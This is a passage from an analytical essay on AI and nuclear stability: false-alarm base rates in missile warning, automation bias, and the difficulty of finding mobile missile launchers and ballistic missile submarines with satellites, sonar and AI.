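How much an alarm should worry an officer depends on how often false alarms occur and on how likely an attack was to begin with. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a system produces 0.1 serious false alarms a year, or one a decade, and never misses a real attack. Then

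share of alarms that are real = expected attacks / (expected attacks + expected false alarms)

If the chance of attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real (0.0001/0.1001). If the chance is 1 in 100 a year, about 9 per cent of alarms are real (0.01/0.11). The second column shows the results if better software cuts false alarms tenfold.

| Chance of attack in the year | 0.1 false alarms a year | 0.01 false alarms a year |
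|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 0.1% of alarms are real | About 1% are real |
| 1 in 100 | About 9% are real | 50% are real |

An officer who dismissed every alarm from the older system in a calm year would be right 999 times in 1,000, but doing the same with the better system in a dangerous year would be wrong half the time. The better system is therefore harder to doubt, and rightly so, because its alarms are more likely to be real. Petrov had reason to doubt his system because it was new and unproven. An officer whose system had worked for 20 years would lack that reason and might never have seen a false alarm.

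Improving the system can still be worthwhile. If leaders would act on 2 per cent of the older system's false alarms, the expected number of mistaken launches is 0.002 a year. The better system does worse only if they would act on more than 20 per cent of its false alarms. The danger is greatest when a leader has a fixed threshold for launching. In the dangerous year, a leader who would launch once an attack seemed more than 30 per cent likely would never do so solely because of an alarm from the older system, but would act on every alarm from the better one, and half of those would be false.

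The calculation changes again if the 1-in-100 risk of attack falls within a single month-long crisis. The older system would produce only about 0.008 false alarms in that time, so about 55 per cent of alarms would be real. But false alarms may become more common in a crisis, when forces are moving and officers are looking harder for an attack. If they became ten times as frequent, the share of real alarms would drop to 11 per cent. Officers could learn little from a low peacetime false-alarm rate about which figure to use.

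Adding a second, independent sensor can help more than improving the first. In the earlier example, the chance of attack that year is 1 in 100, and 9 per cent of the older system's alarms are real. If radar would confirm 99 per cent of real attacks and, by coincidence, 1 per cent of false alarms, its confirmation raises the chance that an attack is real to 91 per cent. If radar detects nothing when missiles should be visible to it, the chance drops to about 0.1 per cent.

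The benefit depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. If the same software processes both feeds, one fault could affect both. Suppose such a fault made radar appear to confirm 20 per cent of false alarms instead of 1 per cent. Only 33 per cent of confirmed warnings would be real, but officers who thought the sensors were independent would still assume 91 per cent were. The US rule that evidence must come from two different physical principles would offer much less protection. A confidence score for fused data therefore needs to come with a record of which sensors contributed to it and whether they shared any processing.

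### Training for an attack that has not happened

Developers can train warning software on data from many real launches. States regularly test missiles and launch satellites, and the old US warning satellites detected Iraqi missiles during the 1991 Gulf War. But there is no such data from a large nuclear attack. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train such algorithms on simulated data, which raises the risk of flaws. An enemy would have good reason to choose an attack that the simulation's designers had not thought of.

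Messmer adds that little data exists on nuclear crises, so a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals. She considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely here. It is also hard to tell how a neural network, the kind of AI that learns patterns from examples, reached its answer. An officer who disagreed with one would have few ways to find its mistake in three minutes.

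Testing cannot fully make up for the missing data. By a standard statistical rule, a system has to run for about 300 years without a false alarm before anyone can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01 a year. Engineers can replay old recordings and run simulations instead, but the recordings come mostly from peacetime and the simulations reflect their designers' assumptions. The estimate of 0.01 that made the better system so convincing would therefore be uncertain. If the true rate were 0.05, a sixth of alarms in the dangerous year would be real, rather than half.

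An opponent could also try to fool the sensors or the software, to hide an attack or fake one. Neuman's reason for keeping a human involved was that data could be corrupted, leaving operators unable to tell whether the output was right. AI that looks for unusual readings could catch some deceptions but would be less useful against false data made to look ordinary. Here too, independent sensors are a better safeguard because an opponent would have to fool more than one at once.

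### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched a set of instruments in a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had no aid. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events.

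The aid also caused a second kind of error. Horowitz's article reports that participants sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were completely reliable. In early warning, the first kind of error would mean overlooking an attack that the software had missed, and the second would mean believing the software's false alarm while a working radar showed nothing.

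Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, giving some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, and greater knowledge and experience reduced this bias. The result is encouraging for training, but these subjects were members of the public and the earlier subjects were students, and neither group faced anything like the consequences of a nuclear alarm.

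Evidence from trained crews in combat is less controlled but more relevant to early warning. In 2003 US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, although human operators were in the loop. Horowitz attributes the errors to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. But the crews had very little time, as warning officers would, so it is hard to tell whether the errors came from trusting the system or from having no chance to check it.

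Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. In the first, people overrate the technology and automation bias is most likely. Disappointment or accidents then produce a *trust gap*, in which people underrate the technology even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked. In the third stage, *calibration*, experience brings expectations into line with what the technology can do.

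Trusting the software too much or too little could leave a leader with less time or a less accurate warning. Officers who trusted it too much might pass on a false alarm they would once have caught, or their superiors might cut the number of officers on watch. Officers who trusted it too little might ignore a correct finding that an alarm was false. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias. He also argues that armed forces have strong reasons to test these systems thoroughly and train operators to question them.

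Warning officers may be slow to learn how much to trust an AI system, because they need to find out when it was right. A driver gets such feedback from a navigation app several times a week. If serious alarms occur once a decade, most officers will finish their careers without seeing one, and a system that made these alarms ten times rarer would leave even less to learn from. Exercises can partly make up for this if they include convincing false alarms as well as attacks.

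### Where the saved minutes go

Time saved in the warning centre does not automatically give the leader more time to decide. Suppose software cuts assessment from three minutes to one. The officers, worried about automation bias, spend an extra minute checking the raw sensor data. The software can give a firmer answer after tracking the missiles for longer, so their commander waits another minute before calling the president, who gets the warning no earlier than before.

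The president may still be better off, because in the base-rate example a more reliable alarm could be worth more than two extra minutes with a doubtful one. Vaddi says the American system has always tried to maximise both decision time and the quality of the information a president receives. But improving the information takes minutes the president could use to decide. An officer who fears waking the president for nothing has a reason to favour quality, while one who fears calling too late will favour time.

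A fuller briefing could also use up the minutes gained. AI that produces more options and more detail may lengthen the conversation unless someone decides what to leave out. Horowitz argues that faster detection would let leaders think slowly and deliberately instead of relying on quick judgements, but they would need some uninterrupted minutes to do so.

Faster detection is also of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, give the example of drones that flew over an American air base on 17 consecutive nights in 2023. Personnel at the base detected the drones but could not establish their intent, and nobody there had the authority to respond. Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, but worry that it will have the same problem at much higher speed. General Michael Guetlein,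 who manages the program, says its controls can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated.

Missile defence and nuclear retaliation would use much of the same warning data but need different things from it. A crew trying to hit a missile while its motor is burning has to act within a few minutes of launch, so it would use any saved seconds for interception. A president deciding whether to retaliate would do better to wait for the radar. If commanders design the software mainly for interception, it may produce very fast alerts based on less evidence.

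A government could instead use better warning to relax its launch procedures. The United States does not appear to plan this. Correll told senators in 2025 that keeping US silo-based missiles at their current alert level was critical. Russian or Chinese planners would therefore see American warning get faster while the missiles stayed ready to launch.

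## Finding and hitting mobile missiles

Russian and Chinese planners also have to consider whether better American sensors could find their mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles. Bracken (2020) writes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that countries have shifted to mobile missiles since the 1990s because fixed sites are vulnerable. Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017) cites an estimate that a missile fired from a submarine has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a hardened target such as a concrete bunker, up from less than 10 per cent in 1985. A launcher on the road has no concrete around it, so it relies on moving and hiding to keep an attacker from knowing where it is.

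### Five steps from sighting to strike

An attacker has to complete five steps to destroy a launcher. AI can help with all of them, but each also depends on things software cannot supply.

| Step | What AI can add | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launcher | Searches far more images and signals than analysts could | Sensors with a clear view at the right moment |
| Tell it from trucks and decoys | Compares shape, movement and radio signals | Realistic examples, including disguised launchers |
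| Keep track of it | Matches sightings and predicts likely routes | Frequent looks at the same area |
| Pass on its position | Combines reports and proposes a weapon | Radio links that work under attack, and someone authorised to fire |
| Hit it before it moves too far | Updates the aim point | Weapons that arrive quickly or can change course |

Bracken expects the main gains to come from combining many sensors, and thinks no single technology would be enough. Satellites, drones, security cameras, phone tracking, hacked computers and human agents might each detect a launcher only occasionally. AI would combine these sightings and select where to look next. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a US research effort to train software to search satellite images for signs that North Korea is preparing a missile launch.

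A failure at any of the five steps saves the launcher. If each step works 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the attacker destroys 59 per cent of the launchers. Perfecting one step raises that to only 66 per cent. If every step works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys 95 per cent, but would still have a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one launcher out of 20. In practice, failures would often occur together, because a jammed radio link or a week of thick cloud could save many launchers at once.

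### How far a launcher can go

Suppose, for illustration, that a launcher drives at 60 km/h and the attacker's warheads land 40 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within 40 km, an area of about 5,000 km². If a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, it covers about 28 km², so the attacker needs about 178 warheads. If the warheads land five minutes after the sighting, the area is about 79 km² and the attacker needs about three.

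warheads needed = (speed × time since last sighting / lethal radius)²

Halving the gap cuts the number of warheads by three-quarters. The warhead counts are minimums, because circles cannot cover an area without overlapping. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) uses an allowance for overlap that would raise one count from 178 to about 280 and the other from 3 to 5.

AI can shorten the time between the last sighting of a mobile missile and the attacker's launch, but the attacker's weapon still has to fly to its target. Fetter and Sankaran give flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles and hours for cruise missiles. Li uses 14 minutes for a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 km away.

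| Sighting to launch (minutes) | Flight (minutes) | Distance the launcher can travel | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40 km | 178 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 km | 107 |
| 10 | 14 | 24 km | 64 |
| 1 | 14 | 15 km | 25 |

Here, bringing a submarine closer saves more warheads than nearly instant data processing. Doing both still leaves the attacker needing 25 for each launcher.

A five-minute gap would require weapons based very close by, or weapons that can change their aim in flight. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the link or even divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. If the attacker updated the target's position at that moment in a 30-minute flight, the launcher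 would still have 20 minutes to move, and the attacker would need 45 warheads. If a conventional weapon destroyed launchers only within 50 metres, it would have to home in on the launcher itself, because covering even the area a launcher could reach in five minutes would take 10,000 such weapons.

### Roads and terrain

Most launchers keep to roads, which can greatly reduce the area an attacker has to cover. On a single straight road, the launcher in the 40-minute example could be anywhere along an 80 km stretch. Each warhead covers 6 km of road, so 14 are enough. A network of roads removes most of that advantage. At China's average road density, which Li put at 0.17 km per square kilometre, the 5,000 km² circle would contain about 855 km of road and require 143 warheads. Hills help the attacker if they slow the launcher. At 20 km/h, it could get only 13 km away in 40 minutes, and 20 warheads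 would cover the whole area.

Li, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applied this reasoning to China's DF-31, a road-mobile missile that can reach parts of the United States. Li estimated the vehicle's size and weight from photographs and concluded that it could use ordinary roads. Li assumed that the United States knew where 20 launchers were when it fired, that its missiles would take 14 minutes to arrive, and that each warhead would destroy any launcher within 2.9 km.

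| Launcher speed | Warheads per launcher, average road density | Warheads per launcher, dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Even if each launcher took 80 warheads to destroy, destroying all 20 would take 1,600, and the United States then had 1,632 warheads of this type on its submarines. Li concluded that movement alone could not protect so small a force and that China would have to keep the launchers hidden. This conclusion depends heavily on the number of launchers. Destroying 100 launchers moving at 40 km/h would take between 800 and 1,600 warheads, so China's nuclear build-up has probably made a barrage much less attractive than it looked in 2007.

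### Keeping a launcher in view

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran say these conditions occur over land in about 30 per cent of hours. They checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at the same time for only 64 of 8,760 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud. In imaging mode, it produces detailed pictures of objects that are nearly still. In moving-target mode, it detects vehicles by the slight shift their motion causes in the frequency of the reflected signal. This shift is hard to detect from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a much larger one.

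Li used geometry rather than field trials to estimate how well a planned American system of 21 radar satellites could see a mobile missile launcher using simple evasion. Each satellite would watch a given point for about 13 minutes before another took over. Three-storey buildings beside the road would hide the launcher from any satellite less than 51 degrees above the horizon, and the radar's moving-target mode would not work from almost directly overhead. The radar would therefore have only about a one-in-four chance of seeing the launcher. Rows of trees would hide it almost completely.

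Turning a corner could also break the track. When a launcher moves across the radar's line of sight, rather than towards or away from the satellite, the moving-target mode loses it for 36 to 100 seconds. If this happened at a busy junction, the radar might not be able to tell which departing vehicle was the launcher. AI could help considerably by comparing each vehicle's size, speed and likely route before and after the gap. But software that picked the right vehicle 99 per cent of the time would have only a 37 per cent chance of still following the launcher after 100 such gaps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance would be 90 per cent.

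China could also put a flat-sided cover over the launcher to deflect radar signals. Li calculated that cutting the launcher's radar reflection to a fiftieth would raise the number of satellites the United States needs for the same coverage from 21 to 200. Cutting it to a thousandth, the theoretical limit, would raise the number to 2,139. A real cover might not get close to that limit, particularly at the front, where the driver has to see out.

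*Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models the attack as well as the search. MacDonald designed several satellite constellations, used repeated random trials to estimate how often each would detect a launcher, and tracked how the area where the launcher could be grew between sightings. The model then covered that area with warheads from realistic arsenals to find how many satellites would make an attack feasible. It would take 50 or more, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that the countermeasures were cheap or already available, and concluded that such systems were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less secure.

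### Telling launchers from trucks

A satellite network that could see every road would still have to distinguish launchers from other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software that mistook one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. An attacker looking for 100 launchers would also find 10,000 false targets, and hitting all 10,100 with three warheads each would take 30,300 warheads.

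A second sensor could help by ruling out false targets. If it ruled out 99 per cent of them, one would remain for every real launcher. As with early warning, this works only if the two sensors make different mistakes, and a good disguise might fool both.

Fetter and Sankaran also cite a US Air Force test, reported in 2021, of target-recognition software trained on images of a single missile seen at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. Newer models would probably cope better with an unfamiliar angle. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2020 study that predicted computing costs would hold back further progress, but models have improved quickly since then. Better models would still lack examples of the best wartime disguises, because a state has no reason to reveal these in peacetime,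 when a rival could use them to train its software.

An opponent can also design patterns that make image-recognition software misclassify images. Such patterns often work on several different models, so the opponent may not need access to the attacker's software. Researchers have not found a defence that stops all such patterns, or a pattern that defeats every defence. A disarming nuclear strike has to work the first time, so the attacker could not learn from its mistakes as it could in a long conventional war.

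### The case that concealment is failing

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They want the United States to get better at attacking such weapons and to avoid reducing its own arsenal. A Belfer Center brief making the same case compares the present with the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraqi mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can collect many more kinds of signal. But the brief still calls finding mobile forces a major challenge.

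North Korea's mobile missiles are much easier to find and hit than China's. North Korea has about an eightieth of China's area, so the same number of satellites can observe each road far more often. Weapons based in South Korea or on ships offshore could also reach a launcher much sooner than a missile fired from the United States.

Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on North Korea's missiles, told Inside Science that he doubted whether the United States could combine all this information reliably and get it to the right people in time. AI has weakened the first part of that objection since 2017, but the second depends on communications and on how quickly someone will authorise an attack. Lewis also expected North Korea to develop countermeasures to any American technology, and Fetter and Sankaran suggest that Russia or China might help it fool American software.

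Lieber and Press's argument is therefore strongest for a small country with few launchers. Li and MacDonald are more persuasive about a large country with many roads and a capable army, though both wrote before the recent growth in small radar satellites.

### Satellites in 2026

Fetter and Sankaran counted 18 radar satellites operated by the Finnish company ICEYE, each costing $5–10 million. By 2026 the company had launched 82, according to ESA's *About ICEYE*. ICEYE (2026) says its newest satellites can distinguish details as small as 16 cm, and the company aims to build one satellite a week (ICEYE, *Advancing sovereign intelligence from space*, 2026). Some of the satellites belong to individual governments, so the 82 do not form a single network.

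Even 82 radar satellites working together would leave long gaps. eoPortal's *ICEYE Microsatellites Constellation* gives an older estimate that 48 satellites would pass over each location twice a day. If visits rise in proportion, 82 would pass about once every seven hours, long enough for a launcher at 60 km/h to drive 420 km. Operators can point the radars at a chosen place, which may shorten the gaps there, but they would then look at other places less.

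Small radars also cover much less ground. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that one small radar can image about a hundredth as much area as one large radar in a 21-satellite design that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007. On that basis, all 82 ICEYE satellites together can image less area than one large radar, although the newest models may narrow the gap.

| | 21 large satellites (2007 design) | 2,100 small satellites with the same capacity (illustrative) |
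|---|---|---|
| Cost of the satellites | $33–46 billion, including design | $10.5–21 billion |
| Time to build at one a week | Not applicable | 40 years |

A government could shorten the forty years by paying for more factories. SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communications satellites in orbit by April 2024. If MacDonald's 50 satellites carried radars as large as those in the 2007 design, 5,000 small satellites might match them for $25–50 billion instead of a few hundred billion. The lower figure excludes launches, ground stations and replacements, and holds only if small radars can detect slow vehicles.

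The United States is building a dedicated system to track moving ground targets from orbit. The Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, hoped to start this tracking in 2027 (Everstine, *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027*). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that satellites due for launch over the following year could "enable" such tracking but were not built for it. By September 2026 the Space Force had set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*.

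Much of the publicly announced money is for tracking aircraft. Defense Daily reported that a 2025 budget law added $100 million for satellites that track ground targets and up to $2.2 billion for satellites that track airborne targets. SpaceX has since won a $4.16 billion award for the airborne mission, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*. Bracken says the major powers keep their plans for hunting mobile missiles highly secret, so a Chinese planner could not safely assume that these sums cover the whole effort.

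Cheaper satellites make it harder to argue that tracking would cost too much. Large numbers of them would also weaken two of Li's methods of evasion, because several satellites could view the same road from different angles. A building or a turn that hid the launcher from one might not hide it from the others. The extra satellites would help much less against trees, tunnels and disguise, and would not make the attacker's missiles any faster. MacDonald's finding about cheap countermeasures has therefore held up better than the cost estimate.

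### What countermeasures do to the owner's decision time

Some ways of protecting launchers preserve a state's option to wait, while others oblige its leaders to act sooner.

| Countermeasure | Effect on the attacker | Effect on the owner's decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | Hide launchers from every satellite | Restore it, unless the attacker could block the exits |
| Decoys and disguise | Multiply the false targets | Restore it |
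| Covers and sheltered routes | Break the track | Restore it |
| Routine peacetime moves | Make old sightings useless | Restore it |
| Jamming | Blinds radars or cuts links to weapons | Restores it while the jamming works, but starting it may look like preparation for an attack |
| Dispersal in a crisis | Spreads launchers over a wide area | Restores it afterwards, but forces an early choice about when to disperse |
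| Quicker launch preparation | Lets missiles leave before warheads arrive | Can replace hours of waiting with a decision in minutes |

Disguise can work without any visible change in a crisis. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a programme to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even with the best satellite images, an analyst could not have picked it out from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. A state could also deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one and use AI to generate realistic false messages. But its leaders gain time only if they trust the deception to work, and that may be hard to test because the rival's software is secret.

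A launcher in a tunnel deep inside a mountain may survive a nearby explosion but be unable to get out. If its tunnels have only a few exits, a government might feel pressure to move its launchers outside before an attack, even though they would be easier to see there. Several exits far apart, or equipment for digging out afterwards, would reduce that pressure.

Quicker launch preparation can either increase or reduce the pressure to fire early. Li cites a Chinese exercise in which preparation began at 9:58 and the missile left at 10:25. With 27 minutes of preparation and only 14 minutes' warning, a leader could not fire before impact and so had no reason to hurry the decision. If preparation took five minutes and assessment four, the leader could fire first but would have only the remaining five minutes to decide. Preparing that quickly would also require keeping warheads on the missiles.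 Li described China as storing them separately, and warned that even an American claim to have reliable tracking might persuade China to combine them. But quick preparation could also make waiting safer, because a launcher that survived an attack would spend less time in the open before firing.

Deciding when to disperse the launchers can be hardest of all. Li recommended moving a few occasionally in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without warheads, because this would be unlikely to alarm anyone. A state that keeps its launchers in garrison until a crisis has to order them out well before an attack. If they need three hours to get out and hide, and an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the leader would have to order dispersal at least two and a half hours before the enemy fired, when warning systems would have no launch to detect. Bracken says no country has ever fully dispersed its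 mobile missiles, and warns that doing so could provoke the attack it was meant to protect them from. Fetter and Sankaran add that an attacker able to see the first launchers preparing to leave might think it had little time to strike.

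## Tracking ballistic missile submarines

Satellites can photograph a mobile launcher whenever it leaves cover, but not a submarine on patrol. Seawater absorbs radar and most radio waves within metres, and light within a few hundred metres at most. Sound can travel hundreds of kilometres in good conditions, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening.

### How navies search

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It makes no sound, so the hunter can stay hidden, but it gives only the direction of the noise. To find the distance, the hunter has to manoeuvre and watch how the direction changes. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance at once. But a missile submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it will often hear the searcher first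 and move away.

Passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking for all submarines despite better signal processing, according to Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Other methods look for the submarine's steel hull, its mass or its wake. The ranges below come from Stefanick and from Fetter and Sankaran.

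| Method | Approximate range | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | 1–90 km in one strait | Quiet submarines and noisy seas |
| Active sonar | 3.5–5 km for one type in the Yellow Sea | The pulse reveals the searcher |
| Magnetic sensor | Up to 1 km; perhaps 10 km for a future quantum sensor | The signal fades very quickly with distance |
| Gravity sensor | A few hundred metres | Range |
| Radar satellite | Sees surface traces from orbit | Slow, deep submarines leave little trace |
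| Laser satellite | Upper layers of the sea only | Cloud, power and decoys |

A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Quantum sensors could provide that sensitivity, but natural fluctuations in the Earth's field are far larger than the signals they would need to detect. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million km² of ocean while staying within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even with a reliable quantum sensor that reached 5 km, scanning that area once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft in constant flight, or 100,000 underwater vehicles. The United States could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine.

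Quantum sensors would be more useful across a strait, or for following a submarine already found. 19FortyFive, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describes a Chinese rubidium magnetometer meant for low-latitude waters such as the South China Sea, where conventional sensors have blind zones. Its sensitivity would match that of a system NATO countries already use, so it might fill gaps near China without reaching much farther.

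A submarine's wake can disturb the surface enough to appear in radar images. However, in Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could reliably search the open ocean for them.

### What better signal processing can buy

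The passive sonar equation shows where AI could help. In its standard form,

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

or SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT. Source level is how loud the submarine is, and transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hunter. Noise level is the background sound of the sea. Array gain is the benefit of combining many microphones. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system can recognise it. Detection becomes likely when the signal excess is above zero. Quieting a submarine lowers SL, while AI mainly lowers DT.

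All the terms are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 3 decibels doubles the power of a sound and 10 multiplies it by ten. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss at a distance of r metres is

TL = 20 × log₁₀(r)

If a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, and the background noise is 60, the array gain 20 and the detection threshold 0, the sound can lose 80 decibels and still be detectable. This gives a range of 10 km.

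| Change | Loss the hunter can tolerate | Detection range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 dB | 10 km |
| Processing improves by 3 dB | 83 dB | 14 km |
| Submarine becomes 6 dB quieter | 74 dB | 5 km |
| Both | 77 dB | 7 km |
| Processing improves by 20 dB | 100 dB | 100 km |

When sound spreads in three dimensions, a 3-decibel improvement in processing raises the range of passive sonar by about 40 per cent, while making the submarine 6 decibels quieter halves it. The same 3 decibels adds only about 19 per cent to the range of active sonar, because the sound has to travel both ways. Shallow water can trap sound between the surface and the seabed, so that it spreads in only two dimensions. In the simplest such case, 3 decibels doubles the passive range and 6 decibels of quieting cuts it to a quarter, although the seabed also absorbs some of the sound.

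Changes in background noise can outweigh a 3-decibel gain. Stefanick reports that the noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. By the equation above, that could change the range tenfold. In the Barents Sea, shipping has been raising the noise by about 10 decibels a decade, which would cut the range by two-thirds each decade. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming seas also change the way sound travels.

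*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) is the fullest recent survey of new technologies for detecting nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). It covers quantum sensors, satellites, lasers, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar is likely to improve detection. Sanchez expects these gains to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". An earlier summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, bases that judgement on algorithms in the unclassified literature; secret systems may be better, but they face the same noise.

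Developers also lack recordings of the submarines they most want to find. *Self-Supervised Pre-Training for Passive Sonar* (Pelham, 2025) studied a partial remedy. A model first learns patterns from unlabelled recordings, then learns to detect ships. But ships are usually much louder than missile submarines. *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* (Pfau) adds that navies will have to keep their models up to date and persuade sonar operators to trust them.

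Some analysts expect much more from combining sensors. ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* warned in 2020 that the task of keeping submarines hidden might become "insuperable". UK Defence Journal argues that AI could produce a confident detection by combining a sound that means little by itself with other data. This works only where several sensors can pick up the same submarine, and with detection ranges of 10 km, that would require a great many sensors. When combining data, software may also join unrelated false alarms into a plausible but false track. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power.

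### Finding one submarine and finding them all

Finding one submarine does not remove the threat of retaliation. Stefanick illustrates this with a search whose assumptions strongly favour the hunters. Five missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 km², somewhat larger than mainland France. The attacker knows where these areas are and sends ten attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, to search them in pairs at 10 km/h. They detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms and meet no resistance.

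If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. But they move, and may slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding a given submarine within t days is then about

1 − e^(−t/63)

The hunters have only about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five after 60 days, rising to 77 per cent after 180 days. The next table shows the same search with the sonar changes above.

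| Case | Chance of finding all five within 60 days |
|---|---|
| Stefanick's assumptions | About 10% |
| Processing improves by 3 dB | About 22% |
| Submarines become 6 dB quieter | Under 1% |
| Hunters can rule out half of each area | About 45% |

AI may help most with the last row of the table. UK Defence Journal suggests that algorithms could learn submarines' navigation patterns and predict where they are likely to be. Ruling out half the search area helps as much as improving signal processing by 6 decibels. Crews can respond by choosing routes at random, but navies have less freedom to vary their ports and repair schedules.

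These figures still count a submarine as found even if the hunters later lose it, but a disarming strike requires knowing the positions of all five at the same moment. If a pair of hunters takes 63 days on average to find its target and then follows it for 30 days, it is in contact about a third of the time. The chance of all five pairs being in contact on a given day is then about 0.3 per cent. If each trail lasted a year, the chance would be 45 per cent.

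An attacker could avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from port. Stefanick considers this the most plausible approach, but it would occupy much of the attacker's fleet in peacetime. If two attack submarines followed each target, tracking five Russian and five Chinese submarines would require 20 of the 50 that the United States had in 2022.

### When concealment failed

The United States did follow Soviet missile submarines in this way. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that these submarines were much more vulnerable than most analysts have believed.

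Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so submarines from the western Soviet Union had to enter the Atlantic between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The US Navy listened for them with a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS. In deep water, changes in temperature and pressure bend sound back towards a layer where it can travel far with little loss. By listening in this layer, SOSUS could detect submarines hundreds of miles away and give aircraft and attack submarines a rough area to search.

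An American submarine could then follow a Soviet one, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the Soviet submarines they were following at least three times.

During the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from Soviet home waters. The Soviet navy could protect the submarines in these seas, known as bastions, which were too shallow for SOSUS to detect them at long range. The Americans responded with ships that towed long microphone arrays and with temporary seabed sensors. They also reportedly learned the timing and tactics of patrols by tapping Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said of the Soviet submarines that the US Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

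No war tested that confidence, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. However, the Soviet Union, which had a spy ring inside the US Navy, behaved in ways that suggest it took the threat seriously.

The Americans benefited from noisy targets and, at first, a known route. Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain such an advantage in quietness over Russia or China. In 2021 an American general said Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. The US Navy also had 96 attack submarines in 1985, almost twice as many as in 2022.

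### Move and countermove

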